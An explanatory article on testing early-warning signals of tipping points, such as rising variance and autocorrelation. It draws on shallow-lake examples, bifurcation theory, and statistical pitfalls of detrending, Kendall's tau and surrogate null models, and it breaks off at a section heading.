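# Testing early-warning signals for tipping points before a transition has been observed

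## What early-warning signals are and why they are hard to test

An early-warning signal is a trend in a system's fluctuations, usually rising variance or rising autocorrelation, that researchers read as evidence of an approaching abrupt change. The idea comes from the mathematics of how stable states become unstable. Ecologists and climate scientists have spent about twenty years studying how far it holds in real systems, and shallow lakes are their most common starting example.

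### A lake with two states

Lake Veluwe, in the central Netherlands, formed in 1957 when land was reclaimed from the larger Lake IJsselmeer. It covers about 30 square kilometres and averages 1.5 metres deep. At first the water was clear enough to see the bottom even in summer, and the lake had wide meadows of stoneworts, algae that grow like rooted plants. Treatment plants and farmland streams then loaded it with phosphorus, and by the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone and cyanobacteria blooms filled the water all year.

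*Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, published by Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues in 2007, traces what happened next through more than thirty years of monitoring. The stoneworts had disappeared at a total phosphorus concentration above 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979, water managers cut the incoming phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Phosphorus and algae in the water promptly dropped to roughly a quarter of their peaks, but the lake stayed murky. Stoneworts began to return only around 1990, with phosphorus below 0.10 milligrams per litre, and the whole lake did not clear until 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

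Bream matter because they are part of a feedback that keeps a lake murky. Scheffer (2001) explains in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* that too little light reaches the bottom of a murky lake for plants to establish. Waves and feeding fish then stir up the bare sediment, and fish eat the tiny animals that would eat the algae, because those animals have no plants to hide in. Where plants are abundant, they hold the sediment down and take up nutrients, which keeps the water clear enough for them to grow.

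*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) uses a simple graph to predict when a lake can persist either with or without plants. The graph plots turbidity against nutrients, with one line for a lake with plants and another for a lake without. Turbidity rises with nutrients in both, but it is lower in the lake with plants. Above a critical turbidity, plants die. When nutrients are scarce, even a bare lake is clear enough for plants, so only the planted state lasts. When nutrients are plentiful, even a planted lake is too murky, so only the bare state lasts. At nutrient levels in between, either state can persist, and which one the lake is in depends on its past.

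The nutrient level is a control parameter, an outside condition that changes slowly while the system responds to it. A stable state is one the system returns to after a small disturbance, and its basin of attraction is the range of starting points from which the system returns. A tipping point is a threshold in the control parameter beyond which the system moves abruptly to a different state. Hysteresis is the gap between the threshold at which the system leaves a state and the threshold at which it returns. In Lake Veluwe, the stoneworts disappeared above 0.20 milligrams and came back below 0.10.

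A bifurcation is a value of the control parameter at which the number or stability of a system's states changes. At a fold bifurcation, the kind in the lake picture, a stable state meets the unstable state that marks the edge of its basin, and both vanish. A regime shift is any large, abrupt and persistent change in a system's state, whatever its cause. A critical transition, in the narrow sense, is a regime shift that occurs because the system has crossed a fold bifurcation, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

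A jump in a record is enough to identify a regime shift, but identifying a critical transition takes much more evidence. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* lists the additional requirements: positive feedback behind the jump, only an incremental change in the control parameter, a two-peaked distribution of states, and hysteresis. The evidence from Lake Veluwe supports several of these, but Ibelings and colleagues hold that field data alone cannot prove that alternative stable states exist. Some of their evidence is also indirect, because they reconstructed the stonewort cover of the early 1960s from counts of the birds that ate the plants.

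Other ecologists doubt the evidence for alternative stable states more broadly. Capon et al. (2015) reviewed claims of multiple stable states in fresh water and concluded that most of the studies lacked convincing evidence or appropriate data. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, compared simulated lakes with and without alternative states to data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If lakes had two states, averaging over more years should not tighten the link between nutrients and chlorophyll (the usual measure of algae), and the data should split into two clusters. In the real lakes, the link did tighten, with five-year averages of nutrients explaining over 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, and no second cluster appeared.

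That result does not quite contradict the Dutch one. In Lake Veluwe, chlorophyll also fell with little delay after phosphorus did. The hysteresis was in the plants, the mussels and the water clouded by sediment, none of which Davidson and colleagues tested. Still, if the standard example of a tipping ecosystem is in dispute, researchers cannot assume that other ecosystems have a fold, and a warning signal that depends on approaching a fold cannot work without one.

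### Why a weakening state recovers slowly

Scheffer (1993) drew the stability of a shallow lake as a marble in a cup. The marble's position represents the state of the lake, and the cup's slopes represent the feedbacks that push it back after a disturbance. In a steep cup, a nudged marble returns quickly. As nutrients rise, the cup becomes shallower and the marble takes longer to return from the same nudge. At the bifurcation, the slope on one side disappears and the marble rolls away.

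Critical slowing down means that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state loses stability. The recovery rate, the speed at which a small disturbance decays, falls to zero at the bifurcation. In the models that *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews, this decline typically starts far from the bifurcation and proceeds smoothly, which would make it useful as a warning. The system's average state may hardly change as the recovery rate falls.

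Researchers could measure recovery directly by disturbing a system and timing its return, but this is impractical for most lakes, let alone an ocean current. However, weather and other accidents disturb real systems all the time, and slow recovery changes the resulting fluctuations. If each disturbance takes longer to fade, today's state depends more on yesterday's. Lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each observation and the one before it, therefore rises towards 1. Variance should rise too, because the effects of new shocks add to those of earlier ones that haven't yet faded. In a harvested population simulated by Scheffer and colleagues, the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 under light harvesting to 0.90 under harvesting close to the threshold, and the standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091.

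Variance is less trustworthy than autocorrelation because it also rises when the weather gets rougher. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) notes that, for this reason, researchers often report the two together.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, stress that variance and autocorrelation can rise before smooth, reversible transitions as well as catastrophic ones. They also describe models in which both statistics fall before the transition, because the slow change narrows the valley instead of flattening it and recovery speeds up. So even in theory, the expected direction of the trend depends on the kind of threshold the system is approaching.

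### Bifurcation, noise and speed

A system can also leave its state without crossing a bifurcation. Dakos and colleagues distinguish three routes. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the control parameter slowly passes the threshold at which the stable state disappears. In noise-induced tipping, the stable state still exists, but a random shock pushes the system too far from it to return. In rate-induced tipping, a condition changes too fast for the system to follow its moving stable state, though a slower change of the same size might not have caused tipping.

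Slowing down occurs when a system gradually approaches a bifurcation. There is no statistical warning of a transition caused by a freak storm or by a sudden, permanent change in outside conditions. The literature is less settled on tipping caused by fast forcing, known as rate-induced tipping. Dakos and colleagues say that it could show early warnings too, but *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the changes for which theory predicts no signal from slowing down.

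Real transitions tend to combine a gradual loss of resilience with a sudden shock. In the Caribbean reefs described in the 2001 review by Scheffer and colleagues, nutrient pollution and heavy fishing, which removed the fish that graze on algae, had probably reduced resilience. After a hurricane badly damaged the reefs in 1981, coral still recolonised the open areas because sea urchins kept the algae down. Then a pathogen killed most of the urchins and algae overgrew the reefs. Indicators computed from reef data might have detected the gradual loss of resilience, but they could not have detected the pathogen. In such cases, a warning can at best indicate that a shock of a given size has become more dangerous, which is useful to know but does not tell us when a transition will happen.

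### From return times to a generic signal

Physicists were the first to know about critical slowing down, from studying magnets near the temperature at which magnetism disappears. Kefi et al. (2013) trace the search for warning indicators to Gilmore, who wrote of "catastrophe flags" in 1981. In 1984 Wissel applied critical slowing down to ecology. He showed that the time a population takes to return to equilibrium grows in a universal way near a threshold, and proposed extrapolating measured return times to locate the threshold in advance. Preliminary harvesting experiments on rotifers, microscopic aquatic animals, agreed well with the theory.

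Little came of it for twenty years. Catastrophe theory, the broader programme for applying such mathematics to subjects from biology to society, had fallen into disuse after severe criticism of its methods. As late as 2001 Scheffer and colleagues wrote that early-warning signals of catastrophic shifts were "difficult to obtain". In 2004 Held and Kleinen reported that autocorrelation rises near a bifurcation in a model of the ocean's overturning circulation. In 2006 Carpenter and Brock reported that variance also rises near a bifurcation in a lake model, and in 2008 Dakos and co-workers found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate changes of the past.

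The 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues joined these results into a research programme. The programme was appealing because the signals arise largely independently of mechanism. Nobody has an accurate model of the thresholds in most ecosystems or in the climate, and the review suggested that a warning might need only a good record of the fluctuations. The review acknowledged that controlled experiments had confirmed slowing down only at bifurcations in lasers and neurons, and that most of the other evidence came from simple models. Research on the signals grew quickly nonetheless. Dakos and colleagues found 887 publications on warnings of tipping points and regime shifts from 2004 to early 2023, compared with eleven from the previous four decades.

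Most of the case studies in that later review reported that the indicators performed well. This is encouraging but hard to weigh, because counting successes before known transitions doesn't show how often the same trend appears where no transition occurs.

### Nothing to score against

A weather service can check its forecasts because it rains often. Scheffer and colleagues noted in 2009 that only some tipping points offer similar repetition. Lakes, rangelands and the brains of people with epilepsy have tipped many times, so researchers may learn from experience where their thresholds lie. They can't do this for the climate or the ocean circulation, because there is only one of each. A warning that doesn't require a model would therefore be most useful for these systems, but nobody can check it on them directly.

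When a system has never tipped, there is no outcome to test a warning against. An alarm with no collapse after it may be false or just early, and if people act on it and no collapse follows, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Evidence has to come from other sources. Investigators can use theory to predict whether a given type of system should slow down before it tips. They can also look at similar systems that tipped under observation, but they then have to argue that the systems are alike in the respects that matter. In simulations, they know a bifurcation exists because they put it there, but this also means the results depend on that assumption. Records from real systems that did not tip are the only direct evidence on false alarms in real data.

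Misses are no easier to interpret. The 2009 review lists several reasons a transition might come without warning: a rare extreme event, a sudden change in outside conditions, a record too short to reveal the trend, or a change in the disturbances that masked it. Each is reasonable, but together they can explain away almost any miss. If the absence of a signal counts as proof that the transition was not the kind the theory covers, no miss can count against the theory. Scheffer and colleagues also suggested that the appearance of generic signals in many systems might hint that bifurcations govern their transitions, but smooth transitions can produce the same signals, so the hint is weak. Investigators need reasons to expect a bifurcation that do not depend on whether the indicators rose.

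Proverbio and colleagues split the problem into three questions. The first, dynamical plausibility, is whether the system can undergo a transition for which theory predicts a signal. The second, detectability, is whether the measurements can reveal that signal. This depends on how frequent and noisy they are, how long a period they cover, and how closely the measured quantity follows the state that matters. The third, predictive utility, is whether the signal gives specific and timely information about a coming transition, beyond what one could learn from ordinary changes in the system or its surroundings.

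The answers to these three questions can differ widely for the same system, as they do for Lake Veluwe. Plausibility is fairly good there, given the lake's feedbacks and hysteresis. Detectability is poor because phosphorus measurements began in 1969 and chlorophyll measurements in 1971, by which time the stoneworts had gone, so there is no clear-water chlorophyll record in which to look for slowing. Judging utility would take a set of lakes under similar pressure, some of which tipped and some of which did not, rather than a single lake that tipped. Simply mapping the plants would also have given warning, without computing an autocorrelation. According to the reconstruction from bird counts, stoneworts covered about 60% of the lake in the early 1960s and 10% by 1967. Proverbio and colleagues examined all three questions for honeybee colonies. They found that models of colony collapse do slow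 down and that hive temperatures show matching trends, but that those trends barely separate the colonies that die from the ones that live.

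## How recovery slows near a bifurcation

The rises in variance and autocorrelation both follow from one short equation for a system that random disturbances keep pushing away from a stable state. The equation also shows how large these signals should be, how late most of the rise comes, and what conditions a system must meet for the signals to appear.

### From random disturbances to two statistics

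Let x be the state of a system, such as the amount of algae in a lake, and let p be its control parameter, such as the nutrient level. Over a short time dt, the state changes by

dx = f(x, p) dt + σ dW

The function f describes the system's own feedbacks. The term σ dW represents weather and other disturbances, where dW is a random kick independent of all earlier kicks (white noise) and σ sets its size. Climate scientists can write the equation this way because weather changes so much faster than an ocean or an ice sheet that its effect resembles random kicks. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach to Hasselmann.

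Suppose that p changes so slowly that we can treat it as fixed for the moment. At a stable state x*, the feedbacks balance, so f(x*, p) = 0. Let y = x − x* be the system's displacement from that state. For small displacements, f is nearly a straight line, so its value is roughly its slope at x* multiplied by y. The slope is negative, because the feedbacks push the system back towards x*. Writing the slope as −α gives

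dy = −αy dt + σ dW

Here α is the recovery rate. Without further noise, a disturbance shrinks in proportion to exp(−αt), so it falls to 37% of its original size after time 1/α. If α is 0.1 per day, that takes ten days.

The variance settles where recovery and noise balance. In each short interval dt, recovery removes 2α dt times the current variance, and the noise adds σ² dt. These two amounts are equal when

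variance = σ²/(2α)

For the autocorrelation, suppose someone measures the system at regular intervals of length Δt. Each measured displacement consists of what remains of the previous one, a fraction exp(−αΔt), plus the noise that has accumulated since. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore

φ = exp(−αΔt)

Statisticians call this kind of series a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). As α falls to zero, φ rises to 1 and the variance given by the formula grows without limit.

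Only the variance depends on σ, so rougher weather can raise it without changing φ. If the kicks double in size, the variance quadruples.

### How the signals grow with proximity

To find out how α changes on the way to a threshold, mathematicians use normal forms. A normal form is the simplest equation with a given type of bifurcation, and a suitable change of variables turns more complicated systems into it near the bifurcation. For a fold, one version is

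dx/dt = p + x²

When p is negative, the equation dx/dt = p + x² has a stable state at x = −√(−p) and an unstable one at x = +√(−p). As p rises to zero, the two states meet and vanish. The slope of the right-hand side is 2x, which equals −2√(−p) at the stable state. The recovery rate is the size of this slope, 2√(−p), so it falls in proportion to the square root of the distance to the threshold.

At a transcritical bifurcation, two states cross and exchange stability, as in models where increasing grazing gradually reduces a plant population to zero. The normal form is dx/dt = px − x². For negative p the stable state is x = 0, where the slope of dx/dt with respect to x is p, so the recovery rate falls linearly with the distance to the bifurcation at p = 0. The recovery rate also falls linearly before a Hopf bifurcation, at which a steady state gives way to oscillations such as predator-prey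 cycles.

The table compares a fold with a transcritical bifurcation. Both systems start with a recovery rate of 1.0, the interval between measurements is 1, and the noise stays constant. Variance is shown relative to its starting value.

| Remaining distance to threshold | Fold: α | Fold: φ | Fold: variance | Transcritical: α | Transcritical: φ | Transcritical: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
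| 100% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 |

When the distance to a fold shrinks a hundredfold, the recovery rate falls from 1.0 to 0.1, φ rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance rises tenfold. Increasing the noise strength σ by a factor of about 3.2 could produce the same rise in variance, but φ would stay at 0.37.

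Most of the rise in variance comes late in the approach to the fold. Halfway there, the variance has grown by only about 40%, which would be easy to miss in a short or noisy record. The gradual transition also produces a stronger signal than the catastrophic one at every distance in the table, so a steep rise is not evidence of a fold.

### Why the signals do not identify a catastrophe

The derivation kept only the slope of f at the stable state, but behaviour beyond the threshold depends on the nonlinear terms it dropped. For example, the pitchfork bifurcation comes in two versions, dx/dt = px + x³ and dx/dt = px − x³. When p is negative, both have a stable state at zero, with the same linear equation and therefore the same recovery rate, −p. Once p becomes positive, the system with +x³ runs away from zero, while the one with −x³ settles into a nearby state that moves gradually away from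 zero as p grows. Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, classes only the runaway version as a critical transition. Hopf bifurcations also come in an abrupt and a gradual version with the same linear behaviour.

Recovery can slow without a bifurcation. In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (2013), Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues simulated a standard model of vegetation under increasing grazing. They varied the carrying capacity, the amount of vegetation the land can support without grazers. With a carrying capacity of 10, the vegetation collapsed at a fold. At 5.2, it fell sharply but continuously, and at 2 it declined smoothly with no bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation, calculated from 200 simulated points at each level of grazing, rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the smooth decline.

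A system tends to recover slowly where it responds strongly to outside conditions. A slight increase in grazing, for example, pushes the vegetation away from its old stable state until the restoring feedbacks balance the extra pressure. If those feedbacks are weak, the vegetation has to move further before they balance the pressure. The stable state therefore shifts by an amount proportional to 1/α, where α is the recovery rate. If the decline is smooth, with no bifurcation, α falls to a minimum where the decline is steepest and then rises again without reaching zero.

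Kéfi and colleagues conclude that the indicators show a system becoming more sensitive, whether or not a catastrophe lies ahead. The indicators are still useful to a rangeland manager, who may also want to avoid a steep but reversible decline. However, the conclusion weakens any argument that infers an irreversible collapse from a rising indicator.

In principle, the shape of the rise in variance is more informative than its direction. Variance grows as the distance to the bifurcation to the power −1/2 before a fold and −1 before the other bifurcations described here. Masuda (2026) fits such a power law in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*. The estimated exponent was 0.57 in one simulated approach to a fold, close to the theoretical 0.5, but could be far off in other runs of the same model. Even a perfect estimate would not distinguish the abrupt pitchfork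 from the gradual one, because they share an exponent. The behaviour of the state itself may help more. Kéfi and colleagues point out that at least one variable visibly approaches zero before a transcritical bifurcation, and that damped oscillations appear before a Hopf bifurcation.

### Four assumptions behind the signals

Du Plessis and colleagues list four assumptions behind this kind of warning: slow passage through a bifurcation, simple, weak noise, enough good data, and closeness to the normal form with steadily changing forcing. They add that researchers do not always state these assumptions and that it is often unclear how to check them in a given system.

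Early-warning signals require a stable equilibrium to lose its stability gradually, which rules out transitions caused purely by a large shock. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) takes "gradually" to mean that the disturbances change much faster than the system recovers, and that the system recovers much faster than the control parameter changes. The second condition eventually fails close to a fold, because the recovery time 1/α grows without limit while the control parameter keeps moving. The system then lags behind its stable state, and the formulas for variance and autocorrelation no longer hold. Kuehn gives the width of the zone where this happens as proportional to the speed of forcing to the power 2/3, so forcing that is a thousand times slower narrows it a hundredfold.

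The seasons drive many systems through a cycle, so these systems have no fixed equilibrium. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, studied a model that jumps between two states twice in every forcing cycle, until the forcing becomes too weak and the jumps stop. When the forcing is slow, the natural measure of stability, the fraction of a disturbance that survives one whole cycle, gives little warning because it stays close to zero almost until the jumps stop. As the forcing weakens, however, the jumps occur closer to the time of peak forcing, and indicators based on this timing predicted the breakdown better than variance or autocorrelation did.

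**Simple and weak noise.** The formula for φ assumes that each kick is independent of the last, but real disturbances often persist, as droughts and warm spells do. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen derive the autocorrelation for disturbances that themselves fade at a rate β:

φ = (α exp(−βΔt) − β exp(−αΔt)) / (α − β)

For a system with a constant recovery rate of 1.0, measured at intervals of 1, the formula gives φ = 0.60 when β is 2. If the weather becomes more persistent and β drops to 0.1, φ rises to 0.96, although the system is as stable as before. Autocorrelation therefore depends on the noise's persistence but not its strength. Longer spells of the same weather can raise autocorrelation and variance together.

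Noise can also be too strong. Large disturbances push the system into states where the linear approximation no longer holds, or out of its basin before it reaches the bifurcation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe how the wait for such an escape shortens just as slower recovery makes a longer record necessary to measure the fluctuations.

The interval between measurements has to suit the recovery time. In the earlier example, the recovery rate falls from 1.0 to 0.1. With measurements every 10 time units, the autocorrelation φ is practically zero at first and is still below 0.01 when the recovery rate has halved. With measurements every 0.01 units, φ only moves from 0.990 to 0.999. The loss of stability is the same in both records, but an analyst could easily miss it in either. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues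 (2025) treat the return time as a more fundamental measure of stability than autocorrelation because it does not depend on the measurement interval. The return time still has to be estimated from a finite record, which introduces errors.

The assumption that a system is close to the normal form and steadily forced matters most for predicting when it will tip. Near a fold, the recovery rate α is proportional to the square root of the distance to the threshold, so α² falls linearly if the control parameter changes at a constant speed. An analyst can estimate the tipping date by extending that line to zero. If α falls from 1.0 to 0.8 over 20 years, α² falls from 1.00 to 0.64, and the line reaches zero about 36 years later. Before a Hopf or transcritical bifurcation, α itself falls linearly, and the same data would put the threshold 80 years away. The estimated date therefore depends heavily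 on which bifurcation the analyst assumes, and the trend in α may not be enough to identify the right one.

Forcing can also change course. One model that Ashwin and colleagues use has a fold where the forcing equals 2. The system tips if the forcing rises from 0 to 3. If the forcing instead levels off at 1, the recovery rate still falls from 6.0 to about 4.0 and then stays there, so anyone extrapolating during the decline would predict a tipping event that never happens. Extrapolation can also miss a tipping event when one system drives another. If the first system tips, it can suddenly speed up the forcing on the second, which may then give a warning only while the first is tipping.

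Other failures can occur even when the forcing is steady. The system may be too far from the bifurcation for the straight line in α² to apply, or may pass through a small tipping point before the large one. It may also have several recovery rates, of which the slowest dominates the data. If the slowest rate stays roughly constant while a higher one falls quickly, the record looks stable until the falling rate becomes the slowest. Ashwin and colleagues stress that even a trend that fits well over a long period may not continue to a tipping point.

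A confidence interval around a predicted tipping date does not cover these failures, because the calculation takes the assumptions as given. Du Plessis and colleagues write that there is generally no accepted way to estimate the probability that the assumptions hold. They want forecasters to state that their forecasts are conditional on these assumptions.

### Systems with many variables

A real lake or ocean has many variables, so a disturbance can push it in many directions. Near a stable state, the linear equation has a set of directions, called eigenvectors, each with its own recovery rate. At a fold, only one of these rates falls to zero. Slowing down appears in a measurement only if disturbances push the system along that rate's eigenvector and the measured variable changes when the system moves in that direction.

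Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found a case where both conditions can fail. In their model, a predator attacks only adult prey. They slowly raised the predator's death rate until its population collapsed at a fold, and the predator population showed no warning signal beforehand. When they randomly varied the death rate of juvenile prey, variance and autocorrelation rose only among the juveniles. When they varied only the adult prey's death rate, or varied all three death rates together, no population showed a warning signal, and autocorrelation fell as the collapse approached.

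The slow direction in this model is almost entirely a change in the number of juveniles. Disturbing the adults sets off oscillations in the other directions, which die away faster as the fold approaches. This could matter for fisheries, where monitoring often counts only older fish. Boerlijst and colleagues found the same lack of warning in a more detailed population model and concluded that universal early-warning signals do not exist. They did not claim to know how common collapses without warning are.

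Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examine the less extreme case of a measurement that mixes the slow direction with other, unchanging fluctuations. The signal must eventually appear if the measurement captures any of the slow direction, but it may appear very late. If the unchanging part starts with ten times the variance of the slow part, total variance grows by only 4% as the distance to the fold halves. By the time the distance has shrunk to a hundredth of its starting value, total variance has grown by 82%, while the variance of the slow part alone has grown tenfold. If both parts start with an autocorrelation of 0.37, the mixture reaches 0.64 by then, compared with 0.90 for the slow part alone. An analyst who mistakes the mixture for the slow part will also think the threshold is further away than it is.

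Whether variance rises near a tipping point can depend on which variable is measured. In a model with inertia, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that the variance of the position grows without limit as the system approaches the fold, while the variance of the velocity stays constant.

In systems with many variables, early-warning signals can produce false alarms as well as misses. If the system is non-normal, meaning its eigenvectors are far from perpendicular, a disturbance can grow before it decays. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) cites work in which this temporary growth alone produced rising variance and autocorrelation while the system remained far from any bifurcation.

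Choosing a better variable can help. In a model of an epidemic on a network where people change their contacts, Kuehn found that the density of links between people could be a better predictor than the number infected. But finding the right variable usually takes knowledge of the mechanism, which generic signals were supposed to make unnecessary. A fair test also requires researchers to choose the variable and give their reasons before they know whether the system tipped, so that they can't explain away a missed transition by saying they chose the wrong variable.

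## Indicators, null models and surrogate data

To test for critical slowing down, an analyst calculates how variance or φ changes over time in a record of the system, then checks whether it rises more than it would if the system's stability had not changed. With a record of 200 weekly chlorophyll measurements from a lake, for example, the analyst has to make half a dozen choices to get a p-value, and most of them can create a trend or hide one.

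### From measurements to an indicator

The analyst should first choose which variable to observe, because a system with many variables may slow down in only some of them. Morr, Boers and Ashwin (2023), in *Internal noise interference to warnings of tipping points*, show that even close to a fold, noise in the other variables can distort the indicators unless the analyst observes a suitable quantity. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems*, advises keeping sensors, filters and sampling intervals constant, since a change in any of them can look like a change in the system.

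Variance and φ are supposed to describe fluctuations around a stable state, so the analyst has to subtract that state from the data. Because nobody knows exactly where it lies in a real lake, analysts usually subtract a smooth curve through the data instead. The curve often comes from Gaussian smoothing, in which each point is a weighted average of the observations around it, over a range set by the bandwidth.

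If the bandwidth is too wide, part of the trend stays in the data. For example, a series of independent random values with a variance of 1 has a true φ of zero, but a leftover straight-line rise of 3 units across the window adds 0.75 to the variance and lifts the measured φ to about 0.43. A lake whose average chlorophyll climbs faster and faster could therefore show rising variance and rising φ without losing stability. If the bandwidth is too narrow, the curve follows the fluctuations, and subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations that critical slowing down should produce.

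Seasons cause a similar problem, because successive weeks resemble each other when both are in summer. Subtracting an average yearly cycle deals with this only if the cycle stays the same from year to year. More flexible methods let the cycle change, but the analyst must decide how quickly it can change. *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data* (2023), a study of the Amazon rainforest, repeated its analysis with a smoother seasonal curve and got almost identical results.

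The analyst then slides a window along the detrended record and computes the variance and φ inside it. A window of 100 weeks that moves one week at a time gives 101 values of each. Dakos and colleagues plot each value at the end of its window, so that the window contains no later data. But the smooth curve subtracted to detrend the record usually depends on later data, so a test on a past transition may use information that nobody had at the time.

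A short window follows changes in the system closely but estimates each value from few observations, while a long one is more precise but averages over a period in which stability may have changed. Many analysts use a window of half the record. *Chemical contamination mediated regime shifts in planktonic systems* (2020), for example, did so on simulated plankton, with a smoothing bandwidth of 25. The Amazon study used three-year windows as well as its standard five-year ones. The three-year curves were noisier, with each point based on only 36 monthly values, but led to the same conclusions.

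Checks like these are most useful when the analyst reports every combination of bandwidth and window, including those that gave no trend. Choosing only the combination with the strongest trend makes a false alarm more likely, unless the significance test repeats the same search on artificial data. Lehnertz also warns against tuning settings separately for each window, because the resulting curve may reflect only the tuning.

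### How much φ varies by chance

Even in a perfectly stable system, φ differs from one window to the next. For an AR(1) series, the standard error of φ estimated from n observations is roughly

√((1 − φ²)/n)

With n = 100 and φ = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.75/100), or about 0.09. An estimate of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a true value between about 0.33 and 0.67.

In the earlier example of a system approaching a fold, φ rose from 0.37 to 0.49 as the distance to the threshold halved. If the analyst measured each value in a separate window of 100 observations, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.13, as large as the rise. After the system had covered nine-tenths of the distance, φ would be 0.73, and the rise would be about three times its standard error. For the rise at the halfway point to be twice its standard error, each window would need about 450 observations.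 With weekly data, each window would span almost nine years, and the lake's stability would have to stay roughly constant during that time.

Once measurements are frequent, taking them more often barely improves the estimate of the recovery rate. Du Plessis and colleagues convert φ into a recovery rate with α = −ln(φ)/Δt, where Δt is the time between measurements. When Δt is short, the relative error of this estimate is about √(2/(αT)), where T is the length of the window. The product αT is the number of recovery times that fit into the window. If 50 fit, the error is about 20%. If the recovery rate then falls to a tenth of its value as the system approaches a tipping point, only five fit, and the error grows to more than 60%.

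### Kendall's τ and overlapping windows

Kendall's τ summarises how steadily the indicator rises. The analyst takes every pair of values, counts the pairs in which the later value is higher, subtracts those in which it is lower, and divides by the total number of pairs. A curve that rises at every step has a τ of 1. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 3 has six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

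Because τ uses only the order of the values, a tiny but steady rise scores as high as a steep one. Masuda also notes that no value of τ is known to be high enough to imply a coming bifurcation, that τ does not measure the remaining distance to it, and that τ can approach 1 when only the noise strength is changing. In Masuda's 100 simulated approaches to a fold, τ averaged 0.78, but a higher τ was not associated with a better estimate of the fold's location.

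The p-value that statistical software reports for τ comes from a standard formula that assumes the values on the curve are independent. In the lake example, however, neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 observations. The record has room for only two windows that don't overlap, but the formula treats all 101 values as independent.

The size of the error is easiest to see when the observations are independent and the window covers half the record. Each step adds one observation from the second half of the record and drops one from the first half. The variance therefore rises or falls by a random amount, unrelated to the previous step, which makes the curve a random walk. Random walks often drift a long way in one direction. For 101 independent values, the standard formula gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.07, so any τ beyond ±0.13 counts as significant at the 5% level. For a random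 walk, it is about 0.5, so most stable records would show a significant trend, and a τ of 0.5 would be unremarkable. A longer record doesn't reduce the error if the window grows with it.

### Building a null model

The remedy is to generate artificial records, or surrogates, in which stability does not change, and to analyze each one with the same windows as the real record. The overlap between windows then affects the real and surrogate τ values alike. If 30 out of 1,000 surrogates have a τ at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 0.03. With only 20 surrogates, the analyst couldn't establish a p-value below about 0.05.

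Lehnertz names shuffling, autoregressive models and Fourier methods as the common ways to make surrogates. The table also lists the block bootstrap and the AR(2) model. Each method starts from the detrended record.

| Null model | How to make one surrogate | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Put the observations in random order | Every value, and so the variance of the whole record | All dependence on earlier values |
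| Fitted AR(1) | Estimate φ and the noise variance from the whole record; multiply the last value by φ, add a new random kick, and repeat | Overall variance and φ, on average | Cycles, long memory and any unusual distribution of values |
| Fourier phase randomisation | Split the record into sine waves, keep the amplitude of each, shift each by a random amount, and add them up again | Overall variance and autocorrelation at every lag | Bursts, skewness and other patterns that depend on how the waves line up |
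| Block bootstrap | Cut the record into blocks of, say, 10 observations, draw blocks at random with replacement, and join them | The approximate distribution of values, and dependence within a block | Dependence that lasts longer than a block |
| Fitted AR(2) | As for AR(1), but make each new value depend on the last two | Overall variance and autocorrelation at lags 1 and 2, on average | Memory that the last two values do not account for |

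All five also remove any steady change in variance or autocorrelation over the record, which makes them usable as nulls.

Shuffling makes the test too easy to pass for most environmental data. An estimate of variance from 100 observations is uncertain by about 14% if the observations are independent, but by about 44% if φ is 0.9, because each observation then adds less new information. A stable lake with strong autocorrelation will therefore show much larger swings in variance than its shuffled surrogates. This difference matters most for tests based on the slope of the curve, since τ ignores the size of the swings.

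An AR(1) surrogate has only one kind of memory, in which each value depends directly on the one before. If the lake has a predator-prey cycle, or if persistent weather drives it, an AR(2) model may fit better. Phase randomisation avoids this choice by copying the record's autocorrelation at every lag. However, it treats the record as if its end joined its beginning, so a record that ends far from where it started gives surrogates with spurious rapid fluctuations. Its surrogates also tend towards a bell-shaped distribution, which an iterative version corrects by repeatedly restoring the original values and then the original wave amplitudes. Surrogates built from blocks of the record keep irregular patterns such as sudden blooms, but each join breaks the link between neighbouring values. With blocks of 10 values, about one neighbouring pair in ten spans a join, so a φ of 0.5 drops to 0.45.

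The choice can decide whether a trend counts as significant, and researchers have disputed it for records from the Atlantic Ocean.

### What a rejected null leaves open

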